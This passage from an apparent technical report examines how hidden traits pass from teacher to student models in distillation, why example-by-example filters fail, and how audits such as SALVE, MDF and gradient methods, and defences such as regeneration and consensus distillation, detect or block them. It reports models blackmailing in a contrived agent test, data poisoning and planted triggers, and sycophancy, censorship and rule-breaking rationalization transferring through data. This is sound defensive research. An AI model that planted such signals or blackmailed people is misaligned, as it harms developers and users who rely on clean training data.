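O'Brien and colleagues also considered why filtering had worked for biology but not for toxic text or compliance with harmful requests. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a scientific fact is precise and appears in a small set of documents, so removing those documents keeps the model from learning it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. If this hypothesis is right, filters will probably struggle with hidden signals,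 because the traits those signals pass on are propensities.

### Google DeepMind's study of inherited traits

Evidence from a production model also supports this. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reported that removing the example answers that show a bad trait is often a poor way to prevent that trait.

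The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion appears when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. A judge rates its intensity from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion is a refusal to believe that the year is 2026. The test asks for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counts how often the model expresses doubt.
- Blackmail appears in a highly contrived test, in which a model working as an email agent can use a person's affair as leverage.

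To find where the traits came from, the team compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on four different sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the prompts stayed the same, differences between the resulting models had to come from the answers.

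Date confusion and blackmail persisted only in students trained on Gemini's answers. Negative emotion hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's.

The team then looked for the answers responsible. Dates came up in the answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts, and roleplay in the answers to 540. When the team used Olmo's answers for the date prompts and Gemini's for the rest, date confusion disappeared. Deleting the date prompts instead barely changed date confusion. The same happened with blackmail and the roleplay prompts. Using Gemini's answers for only these small groups of prompts, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce each trait.

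The filter may have had so little effect here because it can only delete examples. Deleting the prompts leaves a student with no examples of how to behave in that situation, so it extrapolates from the teacher's other answers. Replacing the answers instead gives it examples of different behaviour.

Blackmail had many sources in the training data. One was Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, prompts chosen because Gemini or Olmo's teachers had refused to help with them. These answers raised the blackmail rate even though they made up less than 1% of the data. Someone who found and removed the roleplay examples could easily have missed these answers.

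The team began with seven explanations for why filtering fails. Their experiments narrowed the list but did not settle on one.

| Explanation | How a trait would survive filtering | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Faint versions escape the filter and generalise to obvious ones | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Patterns unrelated to the trait's meaning carry it | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
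| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and takes on habits it associates with Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers suggest a character who would also have the trait | Still possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion |
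| Misleading prompts | An odd selection of prompts distorts behaviour even if the answers are good | Possible for negative emotion |
| Pretraining alone | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail |

In random mixes of Gemini's and Olmo's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. This mildly supports the idea that the model learned a persona in fine-tuning, because confusion would rise this way if each answer added a little evidence about the assistant's character. But many mild examples could produce the same curve.

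The case against subliminal learning is good but not conclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights, but two models from one company may behave alike, and that similarity may be enough for transfer if it is close. The study is also an informal research update on a single student model. It gives the mathematics company little reassurance, because if the company's teacher and student share a base model, subliminal learning could add to whatever else makes filtering fail.

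### Tests with open models

Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the steering-vector study with Blank and colleagues, reproduced much of this with public models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026). The teacher and student came from different model families, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation.

In the negative emotion experiment, Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma 3 27B's answers to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. A judge removed about 1,000 examples that showed even a trace of negative emotion. The student trained on the rest still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale, well above a control student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. A stricter filter, which combined the verdicts of several judge runs, removed almost 2,000 examples but lowered the score only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Nearly all the extra examples it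 caught were borderline.

These scores are low, and most of the student's negative replies were mild. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google from the training data, the new student no longer identified as Gemma, but its replies were just as gloomy. The negative replies therefore weren't caused by the student identifying as Gemma.

Filtering out suspicious prompts also failed to reduce blackmail. Gemma 4 31B blackmailed in nearly every run of the test, and training on its answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved roleplay left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B lowered it to 9%. The trait did not pass to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B or to Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama model was probably too small to follow the scenario.

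For censorship, Conmy used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, it denied about 44% of the documented facts. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training and 35% afterwards, even though a classifier had removed every answer it considered sensitive for China, which was only four in 20,000. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible for the increase, in which case a broader filter might do better.

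A narrower dataset gave the opposite result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions, but its students were no more censored than the American base model was before this training. All three researchers work for CTGT, which offers financial models, so they had an interest in finding that such training is safe. The result is still plausible, because Olmo's prompts cover many subjects and may reveal much more about a teacher's general behavior than financial prompts do.

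In the original experiments, correct mathematics solutions from a misaligned teacher made students with the same base model misaligned. The narrowness of the subject might therefore reassure the company only if its model had a different base model from the teacher's.

Some traits can spread through training data that contains nothing for a filter to catch. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 30 November 2026) describes training students on answers from a version of Qwen3.5-9B that preferred gambles and sometimes rationalized breaking rules to take them. The students picked up this habit of rationalizing, and could do so even when the training data contained only dilemmas in which both the gamble and the safe option were allowed. No answer in such a dataset breaks a rule, so a judge looking for broken rules would pass all of it. The trait transferred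 to students built on Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so the teacher and student did not need to share a base model.

Deliberate attacks can also get past filters. Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden sentiment survived eleven data-level defences and spread between model families. The filters failed even if, as Conmy suspects, they only missed faint associations in the text.

### Why removing examples one at a time fails

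A signal can be visible in a whole dataset even when no single example reveals it. Suppose a neutral teacher includes the number 087 in 2% of its answers, while a teacher that loves owls includes it in 2.2%. An answer containing 087 is only 1.1 times as likely to come from the second teacher as from the first, which is too weak as evidence for any judge to decide whether to keep that answer. Over 50,000 answers, however, the number would appear in about 1,100 instead of 1,000, a difference roughly three times as large as the usual variation from chance.

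Deleting every answer that contains 087 would discard more than a thousand acceptable answers but leave most of the signal in place, because the teacher's preference also changes how often it writes many other numbers.

In the earlier example, 50,000 answers each leaned slightly towards the trait, for a total push of 500. A filter that removes a tenth of the answers for unrelated reasons reduces the total to 450 and leaves the average push per answer unchanged.

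A filter could do better if it measured each example's effect on the model instead of the example's meaning, but Liu and colleagues found that such measurements are unreliable for single examples. Gradient methods that trace a behaviour to the responsible documents have a related problem. They usually estimate what would change if a few examples were removed, and Google DeepMind point out that almost nothing would change when any large part of the data is enough to produce the trait.

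Filters that check one example at a time work when a small number of examples cause most of the harm. Dangerous biology comes close to this case, because the relevant facts appear in relatively few documents. These filters are less suited to removing signs of a teacher model's general character, which aren't concentrated in a few examples.

### The cost of removing too much

Conmy's stricter filter discarded twice as much data for almost no benefit, so making a failed filter stricter may not fix it. Doing so can also cause harm beyond the loss of good data.

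In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of the documents from the final phase of training. Using the classifier to recheck the flagged documents reduced that to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues saw no harm on standard tests but warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways those tests don't cover.

Discarding whole documents also wastes the harmless parts. One article in Rathi and Radford's data was about growing food with little water and mentioned E. coli only in passing. A token filter can remove the sentence about infections and keep the rest. The choice of filter also affected how well Rathi and Radford could later train the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models could tell medical questions from ordinary ones, although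 they could not reliably distinguish one medical subject from another.

Filtering can also introduce a hidden signal. If the mathematics company let a judge discard the least "clear" third of its solutions, the judge's choices could leave a trait in the solutions that remained. A narrow rule that removes a few obviously bad solutions carries much less of this risk.

### When a filter is still worth running

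Filtering is worthwhile when the unwanted content is visible and confined to a small part of the data. For the mathematics company, this includes abusive remarks, faulty steps that still reach the right answer, and rows unrelated to mathematics. Keyword searches can find web links and names that don't belong in a solution. A judge can check the reasoning, and outlier detection may expose a planted group of unusual rows. These checks take little effort for 50,000 short solutions, and even a partial search has some value because a planted trigger can need only a few hundred examples.

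If the company mainly worries that the teacher was a flawed relative of Qwen2.5-7B, the same filters would hardly reduce that risk. The original number experiments also used strict filters, and the traits still passed through them.

A company can still learn about the teacher model from the examples a filter flags. Suppose a judge flags 40 solutions in which the teacher praises a student's wrong method. The company would learn that this teacher tends to flatter. Deleting the 40 would leave 49,960 solutions by the same teacher, so the company should treat every solution as suspect. The experiments on blackmail and date confusion suggest that having a different model rewrite the affected answers would work better than deleting them.

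If the judge flags nothing, the company learns much less than if it flags something. The classifier in the censorship experiment flagged 4 of 20,000 answers, and the student model still learned to deny about a third of the facts.

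## Auditing a dataset for hidden traits before training

A filter checks one answer at a time, but an auditor can combine evidence from the whole dataset. In the earlier example, an owl-loving teacher included 087 in 2.2% of its answers and a neutral teacher in 2%. If the owl-loving teacher wrote 50,000 answers, the number containing 087 would typically be about 140 times as likely to come from that teacher as from the neutral one.

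That calculation requires the owl teacher for comparison. An auditor of a public dataset has the answers and a model to run them through, but doesn't know which of many possible traits to look for. In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to identify a trait from the data without first training a student. SALVE searches for the instruction that best explains the data. MDF adds the data's average effect on a model to that model's activations, and the auditor then checks the model's answers for signs of the trait. Other methods use gradients, which show how the model would have to change to fit the data better.

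### Searching for the instruction behind the data

Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts of Stanford introduced SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. SALVE relies on the fact that a system prompt changes the probability a model assigns to a text. If a teacher model generated number lists under a system prompt telling it to love cats, the same model should assign those lists a higher probability under that prompt than under any other.

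Call the teacher's system prompt s*, and let s be any other prompt the auditor might try. For requests x and the teacher's answers y, the loss of s is

L(s) = E[−log p(y | x, s)]

where E is the average over the dataset. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, except that the weights stay fixed and the prompt varies. It splits into two parts:

L(s) = E[H(p(· | x, s*))] + E[KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

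The entropy H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the model's predictions under s are from those under s*. It is never negative and is zero when the two match, so no prompt can have a lower loss than the teacher's own. Another prompt could tie with it only by producing exactly the same probabilities. Hu, Koyejo and Potts adapt an earlier theorem to show that, under mild conditions on how developers initialised and trained the network, the probability of such a tie is zero.

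The proof assumes an unlimited number of unfiltered answers sampled at temperature 1. It also assumes that the auditor has the teacher model itself and that a prompt gave the teacher its trait. Even if these assumptions hold, the best prompt is hard to find. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁵⁵ possible prompts of 30 tokens, and changing one word at a time gives little guidance on how to improve the prompt.

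SALVE avoids this by starting with vectors instead of words. A model first turns each token of its system prompt into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. SALVE puts 128 vectors in place of the system prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent to make the dataset as probable as possible under the model. These vectors, called a soft prompt, act like an instruction, but nobody can read them because they don't correspond to words.

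The same model then translates the soft prompt into English. With the soft prompt still in place, SALVE gives the model a request such as "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." This often works, for reasons researchers don't understand well. Sometimes the model instead returns a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant or repeats the request.

To make the translation more reliable, SALVE builds it one sentence at a time using a beam search. In each round, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE then uses each of the 64 results as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds, it returns the partial prompt that had the lowest loss in any round.

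### How well the search works

Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested SALVE on four datasets, each with 10,000 number sequences. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a system prompt telling it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. They ran SALVE and the competing methods five times on each dataset. The table shows some of the results, including how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

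| Prompt | Loss on held-out data | Answers naming the animal | Runs whose prompt named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 86% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 80% | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | 4% | – |

For the cat data, SALVE's best prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other methods never named the animal. OPRO has a language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, propose prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts. It produced a "strict numeric puzzle solver", which fairly describes how the text looks. GBDA, which uses gradients to search over tokens, produced gibberish. Its prompts lowered the loss more than halfway to the teacher's level but had almost no effect on the model's favourite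 animal, so a low loss alone is poor evidence that an auditor has found the trait.

LARGO did nearly as well as SALVE. It also has the model translate a soft prompt but doesn't use a beam search, so the translation seems to matter much more than the search in this setting. The test was small, with only twenty runs on one model, and the 95% confidence interval for SALVE's success rate runs from 70% to 97%.

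These datasets did not fully meet the conditions of the proof, since they were finite and the team had removed badly formatted answers. SALVE evidently still works when those conditions are only nearly met. In further experiments, it recovered traits from mixtures of affected and unrelated data, and from teachers given the trait by a steering vector instead of a prompt.

### Traits that are in the data but don't reach the student

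The Stanford team then compared what SALVE could recover with what a student learned from the same data. They used Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-3-7B and two Llama 3 models, each as both teacher and student. The Llama students barely changed after standard LoRA training, but SALVE still recovered prompts naming the animal from their data, which shows that the data contained a signal the training had failed to transfer.

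Hu, Koyejo and Potts suspected that ordinary LoRA training is a clumsy way to learn something that a system prompt can express in a sentence. To test this, they made the training more like learning a prompt. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. In another, they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. Both changes strengthened the transfer and produced it in the Llama models.

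SALVE doesn't predict what a particular training run will do, and it can flag data that would have left the student unchanged. For a public dataset, this is more of a strength than a weakness, because thousands of people may train on it with different settings. If someone trains Llama on a dataset and sees no change, that doesn't show the dataset is safe under other settings.

### Auditing preference data

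SALVE can also use other training losses, which lets it audit sets of preference pairs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to score 740,000 pairs from the public Tulu 2.5 collection with a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They kept 25,000 pairs that agreed with an instruction to be extremely sycophantic and another 25,000 that agreed with an instruction to be evil. Training student models on either set moved them towards the corresponding trait. SALVE then searched for the prompt that would best explain the marked preferences, using OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and four unrelated models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

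A run's success is harder to judge here because a prompt can suggest flattery without using the word. A language model therefore read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model's behaviour. A second model checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt that scored highly. Scores on randomly chosen pairs were almost always near zero.

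The recovered prompts are rougher than those from the number data. One of the sycophancy prompts begins with a promise to give only compliments but then includes the line "I'm very judgmental about carbs". Some of the prompts from Qwen switch into Chinese. An auditor who didn't already know the hidden trait would have to decide which parts described the data and which the model had made up. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the data was about carbohydrates, but a more plausible invention would be harder to dismiss.

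The low scores on random pairs are encouraging, but they don't measure the full false-alarm rate because the second model checked only for sycophancy or misalignment. A prompt that wrongly suggested another trait would also have scored zero. However, the team reports that the prompts from random pairs were almost always generic.

SALVE is therefore the most promising of these audits for preference pairs of unknown origin. It doesn't require access to the model that selected the pairs or to that model's instructions, and in these tests it worked with unrelated models.

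### Adding the data's average to an untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict the student's behaviour directly. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), runs each training example through the untrained model and records the activations at the example's last token. Averaging these over n examples gives one vector for each layer l:

h(l) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(l)

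The auditor then asks the untrained model some ordinary questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of that vector to its activations a(l):

ã(l) = a(l) + α h(l)

If the model starts to name pandas more often, MDF predicts that training on the data would have the same effect. MDF is similar to using a steering vector, but it uses only the suspect data, while a steering vector normally comes from the difference between text with the trait and text without it.

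The panda dataset contained number sequences. The other three contained ordinary instructions and answers from teachers with a preference for the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. Wang and colleagues had screened out anything that looked related to the target. They also told GPT-4o that traits can pass through word choice and tone and had it score the answers for such signals, but it detected nothing. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

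| Target | Named before training | MDF's prediction | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. For Reagan, MDF predicted the right direction but only a mild preference, and the trained model named him almost every time. For New York, MDF predicted a small rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on clean data of the same kind lowered it even further, to 0.8%, so the suspect data did favour New York slightly compared with that control. But MDF did not predict that the training itself would change the answer so much.

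The test probably couldn't have shown a decrease in the trait. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the one that brought out the trait most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so the highest rate in that range can't be below the starting rate. An auditor could use the same rule, since it doesn't require knowing the outcome of training, but it is always biased towards finding a trait.

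This makes false alarms the main worry, and the paper doesn't resolve it. Its table shows a prediction of zero for every clean dataset, but Wang and colleagues entered a zero whenever the predicted change was below a threshold, which differed between models and tasks. Without the original values, readers can't tell how close the clean datasets came to raising an alarm.

Another experiment suggests that some of the effect comes from disturbing the model, regardless of what the vector represents. The experiment measured how often Qwen3-14B complied with 200 attack prompts, using a harmless set of instructions that touched on safety. The untrained model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. Adding twice the data's vector raised this to 47.25%, but subtracting the same amount raised it to 48.0%. If the vector represented a tendency to be unsafe, subtracting it should have made the model safer.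 With a second set of instructions, which never mentioned safety, adding the vector raised the rate to 52.1% and subtracting it made almost no difference, which fits the method's logic better.

MDF also needs oddly little data. For Reagan, 4 and 256 training examples both gave a rate of 17.6% at α = 2. A signal that builds up over thousands of answers shouldn't be just as strong in four. Perhaps each answer had a tone that the filters missed. All the examples came from the biased teacher, and Wang and colleagues accept that a mixture of affected and normal data would be harder for MDF.

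The MDF result also conflicts directly with that of Hadley and Gultepe, who looked for a trait in a model's average activations on number sequences and found none. They first subtracted the average for control numbers, which removes the effect any list of numbers would have on the model. MDF does not remove this effect. The two teams also used different models, so the subtraction may not explain the whole conflict. Still, an auditor who tries MDF should also run it on a matched control dataset and look only at the difference.

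### Comparing gradients

Hadley and Gultepe had more success with gradients than with activations. For each training example, they calculated how the untrained model's activations would have to change to make the teacher's answer more probable. They averaged these changes over the dataset and compared the result with steering vectors for different animals.

A short argument shows why this can work if the teacher itself had a steering vector v added to its activations. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to a vector added at the same place in the untrained model. When v is small, the average of g over the teacher's answers is approximately

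E[g] ≈ F v, where F = E₀[g gᵀ]

and E₀ is the average over answers that the untrained model would write. The inner product with the teacher's vector is then

v · E[g] ≈ vᵀF v = E₀[(g · v)²] ≥ 0

As in the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, the result can't be negative because it is an average of squares, but this argument gives little information about its size. F can turn the gradient until it is nearly perpendicular to v.

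In Gemma 2B, the gradients from each dataset made by a steered teacher aligned most closely with the vector for the correct animal. Steering the model with those gradients moderately raised its preference for that animal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alignment was weaker and steering with the gradients had no coherent effect. For datasets from prompted teachers, the gradients gave no useful result in either model. A prompt changes the activations at every layer and the pattern of attention between words, so there may be no single vector v to find.

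The method also needs a list of candidate traits. Hadley and Gultepe had vectors for 55 animals, and the correct animal was always among them. They say that without the correct vectors they would probably not have identified the trait. An auditor could prepare vectors for flattery, deception and other familiar faults, but would miss a trait that nobody had thought of.

A newer method, GradDiff, seems to remove that requirement. *GhostBusters*, a post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda from 26 November 2026, describes it as an unsupervised way to identify the trait in poisoned data. They tested it on the datasets that Draganov and colleagues had made from teachers that favoured Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, reports that GradDiff produced the labels US politics,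 devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling without being given the targets, and that the labels from ActDiff, a rival method, were less clearly connected with the targets.

These labels are impressive, but they all describe things a reader could see. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy raises the possibility that the filters used on this data missed faint associations, such as answers that mention fish and chips. GradDiff may therefore be good at finding a faint slant in prose, which would be useful, but unable to find a pattern that has no meaning.

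The same post also tested whether an auditor who knows the trait can remove it. Each dataset had 4,000 poisoned answers, and each answer had a clean twin, a reply to the same prompt from a teacher without the trait. According to Barlark, replacing 1% of the answers with their twins had these effects on how often the student mentioned the target:

| How the 1% were chosen | Mentions of the target |
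|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model as judge | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an existing method that estimates each example's effect on training | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, the team's own method | 31% |

Replacing 40 of 4,000 answers halved the effect, which is surprising given how badly filters that delete examples have done elsewhere. Replacement generally worked better than deletion, as it had for Google DeepMind and Conmy, and this may partly explain the result. The setting also made it unusually easy to estimate how changing an answer would affect the trained model. The methods were expensive, and Barlark reports that early tests in more realistic settings gave negative results. The owner of a public dataset would also rarely have a clean counterpart for every answer.

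### Which audit needs what

All of these methods require access to a model's internal workings, so an auditor can't run them through a chat service such as ChatGPT.

| | SALVE | MDF | Gradients and steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must know | Nothing about the trait | Which behaviour to ask about | A list of candidate traits, with a vector for each |
| Access to the model | Gradients, with fixed weights | Activations | Gradients, with fixed weights |
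| Cost | About 1.5 GPU-hours a run for a 7B model and 10,000 number lists | 7 to 12 minutes for a 12–14B model | Less than one pass of training |
| False alarms | Rare on random preference pairs, for the two traits checked | Unknown, because small changes count as zero | The right animal matched best in Gemma, less clearly in Llama |
| Teachers it has worked on | Prompted and steered | Mostly prompted | Steered only |

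MDF took 449 seconds for the panda data on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds, or 42 minutes. A developer with enough compute to fine-tune a model can usually do it once as an experiment, so MDF would have to be very reliable to be worth using instead. However, it predicted 22% for Reagan when the actual figure was 98%.

An audit is most useful when it reveals something that a trial run wouldn't. A developer can test a trained model for flattery, but only after thinking to look for it. SALVE and GradDiff can suggest traits that nobody had in mind. SALVE is the better choice for now, because GradDiff is too new and has too few results for a company to rely on, and it looks best suited to prose.

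### An audit of the mathematics solutions

Suppose the company has concluded from the style of the text that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct probably wrote its 50,000 solutions. The company plans to train this same model and has the weights, so it meets one of SALVE's main requirements. Whether it meets the others is less certain, because the publisher kept only correct solutions, the temperature is unknown, and the teacher may have acquired any unwanted trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

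SALVE always returns some text, even for clean data. Given correct mathematics solutions, it might well recover an instruction to be careful and show every step, because a model with that instruction would assign those solutions a higher probability. The company should therefore also run SALVE on the matched control dataset described earlier, after removing its incorrect solutions. An instruction that appears in both datasets comes from the task or the filter, but one that appears repeatedly in the suspect data and never in the control should be investigated.

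The person reading the prompts should not know which dataset each one came from. Otherwise, they could too easily find something sinister in one set and overlook the same phrase in the other. As in the preference experiments, they can write down what behaviour each prompt suggests before learning its source.

The company can also check the loss. By the argument behind SALVE, if an unmodified Qwen wrote the solutions at temperature 1 with no special prompt and no filter, then no prompt could lower the loss on new solutions below its level under the original settings, except by chance. A clear drop would mean the solutions were generated differently. The difference might be only the temperature or the filter, so the company should compare the drop with the one for the control dataset, which it should generate at a few different temperatures.

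Five runs on 10,000 solutions from each dataset would take 15 GPU-hours at the speed that Hu, Koyejo and Potts reported. Solutions are longer than lists of ten numbers, so the runs might actually take five times that, or 75 GPU-hours. That is more than a trial fine-tuning run would take, but most companies could still afford it.

Before relying on the result, the company should check that SALVE works on mathematics. It can have Qwen solve a few thousand of the same problems with a system prompt that tells it to flatter users, remove any visible flattery, and see whether SALVE recovers the instruction. It can then mix in more and more clean solutions until SALVE no longer recovers it. If SALVE finds flattery when a fifth of the solutions carry it but not when a twentieth do, the company knows roughly what share the audit could miss. A teacher model has fewer choices when solving mathematics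 problems than when generating random numbers, so SALVE may only detect flattery when a large share of the solutions carry it.

Suppose the audit finds nothing in five runs. If each run had a 70% chance of naming a trait, the bottom of the range from the animal tests, and the runs were independent, all five would miss it only about once in 400 times. The real chance is higher because the runs aren't independent. Some traits are harder to recover than others. LARGO, for example, named cats, dogs and eagles in every run but owls in only two of five. If SALVE misses a trait once, it may miss it every time.

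A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the teacher didn't generate much of the dataset under an instruction to behave in some easily described way. It would be weaker evidence about a fine-tuned teacher. If the publisher's tutoring conversations had taught the teacher to praise wrong answers, SALVE might find the trait because an instruction to praise everyone could have a similar enough effect. A vaguer change of character might be hard to describe in any prompt, and if there are several traits, a single prompt may capture only the most prominent one.

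SALVE is unlikely to describe planted triggers, because a few hundred poisoned rows among 50,000 hardly affect the average loss. Auditing each source in the dataset separately would help, if the rows have source labels.

Some effects depend on the training code or on other data mixed with the dataset. In the random-number experiment of Long and Paulo, the signal lay in which numbers the training code skipped, so an audit of the text alone would have found nothing. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data can be nearly harmless until a developer adds clean data to it. If the company plans to mix the solutions with its own tutoring examples, it should audit the mixture and count the same tokens towards the loss as in the real training run.

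## Regenerating data or changing the training to block a signal

After an audit, the mathematics company may still suspect a hidden signal but be unable to confirm it or rule it out. It can still protect itself, because some measures work whether or not anyone has found a signal. Some replace the answers in the dataset, and others change how the student learns from them. The choice depends mainly on whether the company has only the problems, has several independent datasets, has several datasets from one teacher, or knows which trait it wants to avoid.

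### Writing new answers with a different model

The simplest measure is to keep only the prompts and have a model with a different base from the student's write new answers. This removes any pattern that only models related to the old teacher can pick up. The new teacher leaves its own patterns, but these should have little effect on the student because their bases differ.

The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who instructed a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model to be misaligned and had each write 40,000 number sequences. For each pairing of teacher and student, they used the student's probabilities to select the 10,000 sequences that carried the trait most strongly, then trained the student on those. The table shows how often each student gave malicious answers afterwards.

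| Model that wrote the numbers | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Changing the source of the data almost eliminated the problem for the Qwen and Gemma students. The Llama column is uninformative, because that student hardly became malicious even when trained on Llama's own numbers. But in a parallel experiment with owls, the Llama student named the owl in 6.8% of answers after training on Llama's numbers and in less than 1% after training on the other two models' numbers, about the same as before training.

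The company's situation would be easier than that of these students, since a replacement teacher would normally have no planted trait and nobody would select its most potent examples. But the experiment used only numbers. The datasets about Catholicism showed that a faint slant in prose can cross between model families. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which filtered records of AI agents at work transmitted unsafe behaviour.

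New answers also bring the new teacher's ordinary habits. When Google DeepMind replaced Gemini's answers on a small group of prompts, date confusion disappeared only because the replacement teachers didn't have it. Regeneration also keeps the same prompts, so it can't fix a problem caused by an odd selection of prompts.

The new teacher should receive only the prompt, not the old answers to paraphrase. However good those answers are, a faithful paraphrase keeps the old teacher's choices about what to include. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a planted trait survived even when another model paraphrased every example.

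Paraphrasing can also add a signal to text that had none. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that preferred a particular animal paraphrased ordinary text, and a second copy trained on the result. Of the five animal preferences tested, two transferred strongly to the student, two weakly and one not at all. Blank and colleagues got a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A teacher that liked tigers paraphrased Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and its student came to like tigers too. Both teams filtered the text for traces of the animals, though neither could completely rule out that some remained. A model unrelated to the student is therefore a safer choice for tidying up an old, human-written archive.

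A model's name doesn't reliably show which model it was built from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, has "DeepSeek" first in its name but started from a Qwen2.5 model, so it would be a bad choice for replacing Qwen's solutions. The user should look up the base model in the documentation.

Preference data needs more work because the choice of pairs and labels can carry a trait between model families. The user has to replace both answers to each prompt and have someone label the new pairs, which leaves little of the original dataset except its prompts.

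### Combining several independent datasets

Sometimes the answers are worth keeping, for example because they contain expert knowledge that no available model can reproduce or use a format that took years to develop. If several sources offer data for the same task, a user can try to train a model to learn only what the sources have in common.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a way of doing this called Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. They first posted the work in July and expanded it in October. The method has three steps:

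1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Go through all the prompts and write a new answer to each, one token at a time. At every token, combine the teachers' probabilities using a rule that favours agreement.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the new answers.

The combining rule determines whether the method works. Suppose one dataset came from a model that prefers pandas. When asked for a favourite animal, the teacher trained on that dataset gives "panda" a probability of 0.20, while a teacher trained on a different dataset gives it 0.02. Averaging the two gives 0.11, which keeps half of the unwanted increase. Taking the minimum gives 0.02, which removes all of it.

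The minimum rule applies this to every token v. If pᵢ(v) is the probability from teacher i,

p(v) = minᵢ pᵢ(v) / Σᵤ minᵢ pᵢ(u)

The division makes the probabilities add up to one again, which can raise them slightly. For instance, if the minimums for all tokens add up to 0.8, the probability of "panda" rises from 0.02 to 0.025.

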